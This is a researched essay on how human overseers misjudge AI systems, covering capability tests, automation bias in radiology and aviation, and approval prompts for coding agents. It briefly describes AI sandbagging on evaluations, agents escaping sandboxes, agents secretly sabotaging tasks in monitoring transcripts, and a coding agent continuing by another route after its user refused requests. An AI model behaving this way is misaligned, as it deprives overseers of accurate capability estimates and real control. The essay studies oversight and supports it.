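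METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR looked at published work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. By 2026, then, people were probably right that AI made them faster, but it is doubtful that they knew by how much.

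### Right once, wrong the next time

An overseer who sees an AI system complete a task once has learned that it can do the task, but she may mistake that capability for reliability and expect it to succeed every time. Published test scores can encourage the same error.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 current models on 544 easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

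The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Weaker models were far less consistent. One could answer almost every group of variants correctly at least once, but only 19 percent of the groups consistently.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97 percent chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89 percent of the time. An agent that took sixty steps at that rate would finish without an error only 16 percent of the time. It might notice and repair some of its errors, so it wouldn't necessarily fail the other 84 percent of the time. But an overseer who has seen a score of 97 percent may not expect any errors.

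Kelly and colleagues looked for questions on which a failure would surprise people, so the failure rates don't reflect everyday use, but the types of failure are still informative. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. An overseer whose agent works from screenshots should not assume that the agent sees the screen as well as it writes about it.

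### Abilities that overseers miss

AI systems have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest, but Kelly and colleagues point out that they still fail at simple tasks. A person who couldn't count the mugs in a picture would be unlikely to win a programming competition, so someone who sees a model miscount mugs can easily underestimate it, especially because people give so much weight to mistakes on easy questions.

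Underestimating an AI system is one of the false beliefs that Barrett and colleagues list, and it can lead an overseer to rely on safeguards that would contain only a weaker system. OpenAI made this mistake in July 2026, when it assumed that its agents could not escape their sandboxes. An overseer who underestimates an agent like this will set both r and L too low in the approval rule.

Underestimating an AI system is less dangerous than overestimating it, but it wastes effort. An overseer who does not believe an agent can write a routine test may rewrite the test herself, which leaves her less time for the changes that need her attention.

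Developers test models before release to avoid underestimating what they can do. These tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has that ability, but a model that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. The testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

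Sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose, can make a reassuring result much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of having a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass a test for it 95 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 1 percent. But if a model with the ability would recognise the test and fail on purpose half the time, the chance after a failed test is about 12 percent. A developer who overlooked sandbagging would underestimate that chance by a factor of nearly ten.

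Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

A test can also become so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks, and the scores no longer show how much stronger each one is. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, this has happened to Anthropic's best tests of whether AI can automate research. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were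 also getting harder to measure, based on METR's tests of public models.

### How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic also wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects such progress and AI is plausibly the cause.

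The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

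In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The numbers in the two versions hardly differ, so METR is mostly objecting to how Anthropic presented its estimate. The presentation still matters because a regulator who had only the public sentence could reasonably have believed that Anthropic was below the line, while Anthropic thought it might be above it.

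METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The range is so wide that nobody could have been sure in August whether the factor was above or below two.

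In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that this is different from how much faster research progresses overall, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already objected to similar evidence in Anthropic's February report, finding that a staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk.

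Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Outsiders cannot easily judge the speedup for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

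In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

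If models do improve twice as fast, an overseer's beliefs about what they can do will go out of date in about half the time.

### Beliefs that were true until an update

An update can suddenly make an overseer's belief about a system false, even if the new version is better. Take the radiologist from the first section, whose tool flags bleeding on head scans. Suppose the tool misses 20 of every 100 bleeds, and the missed ones are all close to the skull. She has learned this, so she always examines that area herself and relies on the tool for the rest, and no bleeds are missed.

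The manufacturer then releases a version that misses only 8 bleeds in 100, none of them near the skull. If the radiologist carries on as before, she and the tool now both miss those 8, even though the tool makes fewer than half as many mistakes as it used to.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) showed in an experiment that updating an AI system to be more accurate could make a person and the system perform worse as a team. The researchers built a game called CAJA in which a person makes decisions with advice from an AI system. They made the game abstract so that previous experience wouldn't give anyone an advantage. Players had to learn during the game when they could rely on the system.

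They also proposed a way to retrain a system so that updates stay *compatible* with what its users have learned. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes the training as adding an extra penalty for any mistake that the old version did not make. For the radiologist's tool, missing a bleed in the middle of the brain would then count for more than missing one near the skull. On three datasets, the method made updates more compatible, and they were still highly accurate.

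Compatibility usually involves a trade-off, because a system that must avoid new mistakes may have to keep some of its old ones. The 2020 work adapted the update to each user to improve this trade-off. One version of the method improved it by 72 percent for one user and worsened it by 21 percent for another.

CAJA is much simpler than supervising a coding agent, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it would be for today's systems. Players of a short game also get quick feedback on their decisions, while a radiologist may not find out for months that the tool missed a bleed, and a developer may not discover a bad change until the code fails.

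Overseers can also keep distrusting a system after it has improved. A radiologist might still check the edge of every scan for mistakes that the new version no longer makes, when she could spend that time on the places where it now fails.

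## Misjudging how often an AI system is right

A radiologist who keeps rechecking places where an improved tool no longer makes mistakes is relying on it too little. Much of the research on automated aids began with the opposite problem, *automation bias*, in which people follow an aid's advice, or assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of checking other available evidence. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term to a study of pilots in a simulated flight.

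Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows an AI tool's wrong advice despite better evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might order treatment for a bleed that the tool flagged but the scan does not show. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the tool did not alert her, despite other signs of the problem. The radiologist might overlook a visible bleed because the tool did not flag it.

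*Complacency* is a vaguer term. Alberdi and colleagues found no agreed definition, but most definitions describe a contented person who is unaware of danger and does not examine the raw data carefully enough. The term also implies that the person is at fault, although the aid may be the cause.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the aid is. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. For example, a hurried doctor may rely on an aid she doesn't trust.

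### Experiments with wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who did the same task without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 students using a basic flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the computer was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were.

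Students with the computer responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the instruments responded to 97 percent of the same events. Many students with the computer also followed its wrong recommendations when the instruments contradicted them. The experiment shows that an aid can make people miss events they would otherwise have noticed. It does not show that people are better off without aids, because the computer did help when it was right.

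Students in a basic simulator have little at stake and little experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

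| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

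The radiologists did not rate any mammograms without suggestions, and they would have got some of those 12 wrong anyway, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. A real tool that was wrong on 30 percent of mammograms would probably not stay in use for long.

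The radiologists also rejected correct suggestions. Averaged over the 40 mammograms, the rates in the table come to about 62 percent correct for the inexperienced group, 64 percent for the middle group and 71 percent for the most experienced. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they erred on most mammograms where the suggestion was wrong and also overruled about one in five correct suggestions.

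*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

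Doctors who received only sound recommendations from an AI model scored 84.9 percent on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 20. Use of the model was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

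Automation bias probably does not explain all 14 points. Even a doctor who spotted every planted error would have had to solve those three cases alone, while doctors in the other group had good advice on all six. A third group with no AI would have shown how many points came from losing good advice and how many from following bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that measured their accuracy without AI as a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below that baseline.

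### When the model is unsure

Developers often plan to send a case to a person when the AI system is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can correct a model's mistakes on these cases. *Complementarity* means a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, which is possible only if they make different mistakes.

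The researchers gave 1,886 questions to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception by an AI assistant. On 122 of the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers compared people who worked unaided with others who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| Questions | Correct when unaided | Correct when shown two answers | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
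|---|---|---|---|
| 46 that the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (6 to 29) |
| 76 that the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2 to 13) |

People improved a lot when the model's first answer was right but had no meaningful gain when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they still adopted one of the model's two suggestions 61 percent of the time, and were right in 22 percent of those cases because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected both suggestions were right 29 percent of the time.

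Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. That reasonably describes some of the answers, but wrong suggestions did not make people less accurate on average. The two confidence intervals also overlap, so the difference between the gains is uncertain. The model was right on 38 percent of these questions, while unaided people were right on 28 percent. A participant who knew only these two figures would have been sensible to take the model's answer every time.

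For an overseer, though, 38 percent is a poor result. People who saw the suggestions did no better than the model alone, so consulting people added almost nothing on the questions where the model most needed help.

A model's confidence may also be a bad guide to when it needs help. On the questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set of 106 transcripts, in which an agent might be secretly sabotaging its task, the model remained highly confident but was wrong about 40 percent of the time. An overseer who stepped in only when this model was unsure would misjudge its reliability in the cases that matter most for safety.

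### Accurate advice that people ignore

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists can also make too little use of an accurate system. They asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. They improved accuracy when the system was confident and reduced it when the system was uncertain.

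Each radiologist estimated the probability that a patient had a given disease, so the researchers could compare her estimate with the one given by Bayes' rule. The radiologists gave the system's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. If a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of pneumonia and the system then supplies new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, her estimate should rise to about 71 percent. If she gives that evidence only half its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale, multiplying the odds by about 3.2 instead of 10), her estimate will rise only to 44 percent.

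The radiologists also treated the system's prediction as independent of what they had seen, which leads to giving it too much weight. If the system is responding to a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, she counts the shadow twice when she adds the prediction to her own impression. So the same radiologist can give too little weight to a prediction that adds something new and too much to one that repeats what she knows. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI system than to have a radiologist use the system's advice.

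Doctors may also get too little from language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let half of them use a model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent for doctors with the model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

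The doctors had to write their own questions to the model and may have got worse answers than the researchers did, so that gap does not prove that they ignored good answers. If their answers were worse, it would help to teach them to ask better questions, and trusting the answers more would do little good.

In the complementarity study, people did not have to write questions, because the suggestions were already on the screen. Among all the low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues found 15 on which wrong suggestions led the majority away from an answer that unaided people got right, and 20 on which the majority did not take a correct suggestion. On long reading passages, people seemed to have made up their minds before they looked at the suggestions. On some hard science and logic questions, the correct answer was often the model's second suggestion, and people may have fixed on the first.

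### Giving up on an aid after a mistake

People can also stop using an aid altogether. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast things such as how well business students would do. They chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, which in several experiments meant their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

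Some loss of confidence after an error is reasonable. If a tool has been right in 19 of 20 cases and gets the next one wrong, its accuracy falls from 95 to about 90 percent. But a user who is right 80 percent of the time without the tool should still follow it if she has nothing else to go on. The participants in these experiments abandoned a better forecaster at their own expense, so a wish to save effort or avoid blame would not easily explain their choice.

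An aid that gives many false alarms can have a similar effect within a single case. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. If the software correctly marks a cancer but also makes many obviously wrong marks, the radiologist may conclude that the marks on this image mean nothing, dismiss the correct one, and miss the cancer.

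These results are consistent with the experiments on automation bias, although the two may seem to conflict. In both cases, people judge an aid by the errors they happen to notice, so they have little reason to doubt it if they rarely find out that it was wrong, and may doubt it too much after watching it fail.

### Is automation bias a false belief?

Automation bias looks like the result of a false belief about reliability. This explanation is correct only if people overestimate how often an automated aid is right, they follow its bad suggestions because of that overestimate, and knowing the true figure would be enough for them to catch the errors.

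Some people clearly overestimate the aid. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten. The system was right on only 28 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. But the radiologists rated their own skill at two out of ten, so they would still have had good reason to follow the system if someone had told them it was right 70 percent of the time. The test in the first section is whether correcting the belief would change the decision. By that test, many of their errors did not depend on the overestimate.

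Other people make the same errors without obviously overestimating how often the system is right. Skitka and colleagues told their students to believe the other source when it disagreed with the computer, but many followed the computer anyway. Alberdi and colleagues found signs of automation bias among users of the mammogram software who said they distrusted it. These users relied on the software more than usual when a cancer was hard to detect and they had no better evidence.

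This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A person can say she distrusts a tool in general and still believe what it tells her about a particular image. The students may also have forgotten the warning once they were busy, much as some of Sarter and Woods's pilots knew how the automatic throttle worked but did not use that knowledge when they needed it.

#### Attention

A person who overestimates an automated aid may miss its failures for some other reason. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that attention plays the central role in these misses. In the research they review, people mostly miss automation failures when they are doing other tasks at the same time. Both experts and novices miss them, and practice alone does not solve the problem.

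Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran one of the main experiments behind this account. Participants had to keep a simulated aircraft on course and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. They often missed faults that the system failed to detect, but they missed few when monitoring the gauges was their only task. A person could hold the same belief about the automation in both situations.

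Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss a failure of attention in which people check the evidence that contradicts an automated aid but do not take it in. A rule requiring overseers to open the evidence would not help here, because they have already opened it.

Beliefs about reliability still have some influence, because people tend to stop watching things that they expect to work. In the 1993 experiment, participants missed more faults when the automation's reliability stayed the same than when it kept changing. They probably learned what to expect from the steady automation and moved their attention to the other tasks. Overestimating a system's reliability could therefore indirectly cause a person to miss a failure, hours after they last thought about its reliability.

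#### An accurate belief and a missed failure

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that an overseer who knows exactly how reliable a system is can still miss a failure. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so a sensible operator checks reliable equipment less often than unreliable equipment. Sooner or later the reliable equipment will fail between checks. Missing that failure does not show that the operator was complacent. To show that, an investigator would have to work out how often she should have checked and find that she checked less often.

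Suppose a tool is wrong in one case in 1,000, a check takes one unit of effort and always finds the error, and a missed error does as much harm as 500 units of wasted effort. Checking 10,000 cases would take 10,000 units of effort and prevent about 5,000 units of harm. The overseer is therefore right not to check, even though she will miss all ten errors. Anyone who reviewed only those ten cases would see an overseer who never questioned the tool.

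If a missed error causes a loss of 5,000 units instead, she should check every case. So the argument excuses an overseer from checking every case only when the burden of checking outweighs the expected loss from missed errors. It is weakest for rare and irreversible harms, such as the loss of a production database, where even a very reliable system may be worth checking each time.

Alberdi and colleagues describe a similar effect in mammography. A radiologist who knows that the software finds most cancers may decide to recall women with borderline signs only when the software marks the same area. This keeps needless recalls manageable, and she may miss fewer cancers overall, but she will miss some that she would have caught without the software. She misses them because she has changed her criterion for recall, which can happen even if none of her beliefs are false.

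#### Effort and blame

People may also follow an aid they know is unreliable because checking it is too much trouble. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators knowingly depend on imperfect aids to save mental effort for other tasks, especially when they are busy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check. That fits the effort explanation, although people may also doubt their own judgement more on hard cases.

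Deferring to an AI system can protect a person from blame. Suppose a missed disease harms the patient 99 times as much as a needless test, but a doctor who followed the hospital's tool expects to suffer only four times as much from a missed disease as from a needless test. The patient is better off being tested whenever the chance of disease is above 1 percent. If the doctor considers only her own losses, she will accept the tool's all-clear until the chance reaches 20 percent. She could do this even if she knew the tool's error rate exactly. A developer who approves an agent's commands without reading them could have the same motive.

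Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of responsibility in a second experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the other students. Accountability gave them no new information about the computer's reliability, so a lack of that information cannot fully explain the other students' errors. But the accountable students may have learned more about the computer by checking it more often.

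Mistaken beliefs about how often an AI system is right therefore explain some of overseers' errors, but they are not a general explanation. They best explain the errors of people who have seen only an aid's successes and could do better on their own. The explanation fits poorly for a busy pilot, a doctor protecting herself, or a novice who correctly thinks the machine is more likely to be right than she is. Giving people an accurate error rate would probably help the first group but change little about what the others do.

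### Separating belief, effort and incentive

Researchers cannot tell from an error rate or a measured decision criterion which of these causes was at work. They have to measure something besides the final decision, or change one possible cause while keeping the others fixed.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, took up Moray and Inagaki's challenge by comparing the information participants checked with the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. This gives a standard for how much checking would have been enough, but not for how much was worth doing, which also depends on the effort a check takes and the harm an error would cause.

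| What researchers measure or change | What it can show | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate people think the aid is, and how good they think they are | Whether a false belief exists, and whether correcting it should change the decision | Dratsch and colleagues |
| The probability people give in each case | Whether they give the advice too much or too little weight | Agarwal and colleagues |
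| Which information people check, compared with what a full check needs | Whether they looked for the error at all | Bahner and colleagues |
| The number of competing tasks | Whether errors depend on limited attention | Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh |
| Whether people are accountable for their accuracy | Whether incentives matter | Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in 2000 |

Each of these measurements is incomplete. A radiologist who never looks at part of an image may trust the software or may be short of time. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) mentions that Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking next. Eye tracking would show where radiologists looked, but to find out why, the researchers would still have to ask them what they believed and vary their workload.

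A more direct experiment would change beliefs and incentives separately. Researchers could tell half of a group of radiologists the tool's true error rate, then pay half of the informed radiologists and half of the others for catching its mistakes. If learning the error rate was enough to reduce missed cancers, a false belief had probably caused some of them. If only the payment helped, the radiologists had been able to find the cancers but had not thought it worth the effort. If neither helped, and eye tracking showed that they had looked straight at the tumours, they had probably failed to take in what they saw or could not recognise it without help.

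## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

A coding agent that asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command lets its user approve or reject each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called these approval prompts "a safe default", but in August 2026 the company published evidence that people who answer such prompts let most dangerous commands through.

### What an approver has to know

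To answer an approval prompt well, the user needs to know what the command will do, which files or systems it will affect, whether the task requires it, and whether anyone can undo it. Most prompts provide little of this information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the usual prompt shows a raw command on a single line, and some products display only "Allow this action?"

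*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. A few reports involved both. Even when a command is readable, reviewing it may not prevent damage, as Grigorev's case showed.

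Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an overseer needs to know the system's abilities and limits, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. An approval prompt gives the overseer a chance to intervene, but not the knowledge to use that chance well.

An overseer who refuses a request can also be wrong about what the refusal prevents. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) was debugging with OpenAI's Codex and refused several of its requests. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who stops an agent from reading a password file may believe she has prevented everything that requires the password, when she has blocked only one way of getting it.

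### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's automated check.

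| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, so adding a person to the check raised the share caught by only 0.6 percentage points. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so these commands were apparently harder for people too.

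A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a command is safe. Claude Code's users refuse about 3 percent of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they approved 97 percent of harmless commands and 86 percent of dangerous ones. Learning that one of them had approved a command would then lower the odds that it was dangerous by only about 11 percent (a likelihood ratio of 0.89).

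The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It gave no false-alarm rate for the check, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. It also did not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If the timing was not random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been those who clicked fastest, and part of the decline could reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of answering more prompts.

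The testers were not working on their own projects either, so they had little to lose. A tester who thought the worst outcome was a broken test machine would set L very low in the approval rule, and could then approve a dangerous command without being mistaken about anything. Each session contained only one planted danger, so the study cannot show whether people become more careful after they catch one.

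Figures from real use avoid the artificial setting but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were harmless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they clearly read some of what they are asked to approve, although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

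Many users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have written allow rules for shell commands. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3 percent of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

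### Did the testers read the commands?

The detection rate of about 14 percent could mean that the testers read every command but judged most of the dangerous ones safe, or that they read about one prompt in seven and caught every danger they read. They would have held a false belief about the command in front of them only in the first case.

Many people say they do not read permission requests carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 AI agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they had used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

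Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 ordinary computer users approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task. Participants blocked these 59.6 percent of the time and allowed the actions that the task required 94.1 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.8.

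If a reviewer with this d' rejected only 3 percent of harmless requests, she would still catch about 47 percent of the bad ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Greater reluctance to refuse therefore does not alone explain the difference. The testers may have found shell commands harder to judge than Yan's plain-language descriptions, or they may not have read many of the commands, but the two tasks are too different to tell which.

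### Rarity, fatigue and trust in other safeguards

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who look for weapons in luggage or cancers on scans. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when 1 percent of bags contained one as when half did. This *prevalence effect* also occurs in trained radiologists and security officers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that these tasks differ from watching for a brief signal because the image stays until the person moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so a user who misses a danger still had the chance to see it.

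*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but they could tell targets from other things about as well as when targets were common. The average change in this threshold, called the criterion, was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but this is probably an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report bigger changes.

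The change was greater when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Developers get a rough version of this feedback when they approve a command and nothing bad happens.

The approval rule supports requiring stronger evidence when harm is rare, but harm would have to be extremely rare to justify approving a clearly dangerous command. Suppose such a command is 1,000 times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. With L = 99 and B = 1, a user who has read the command should approve it only if she believes that fewer than one action in 99,000 is harmful, and fifty safe prompts are too few to support that belief.

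A belief that harm is rare more plausibly affects whether people read approval prompts at all. If a user thinks one command in 10,000 is harmful, she expects reading a prompt to save her at most about a hundredth of the loss from wrongly blocking a harmless command. She will conclude that reading isn't worth the trouble. But if the true rate is one in 200, reading could save her 50 times as much.

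Rarity may also cause misses by letting people's minds drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10 percent of screens for some people and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, the target's rarity explained little more once they accounted for mind wandering.

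Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect. Their participants received no feedback, which might be why a change of criterion mattered less in this experiment than in others.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent could be due to fatigue, or to testers learning from 50 harmless prompts that danger is rare. Neither explains why testers missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they had answered few prompts. They may have picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in earlier work, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models how review gets worse as approvals accumulate, but its curve comes from a simulation, and nobody has yet fitted it to real reviewers.

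People may also relax because they expect something else to catch errors. Some of the developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention when their agent worked in a sandbox. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested a similar effect with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. The robot marked every defect in three rounds, then missed five in the last. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups uncovered almost all of each image, so students working with the robot seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them.

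Knowing about another check does not always make people miss more. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people inspected images one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching but did not find fewer targets, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

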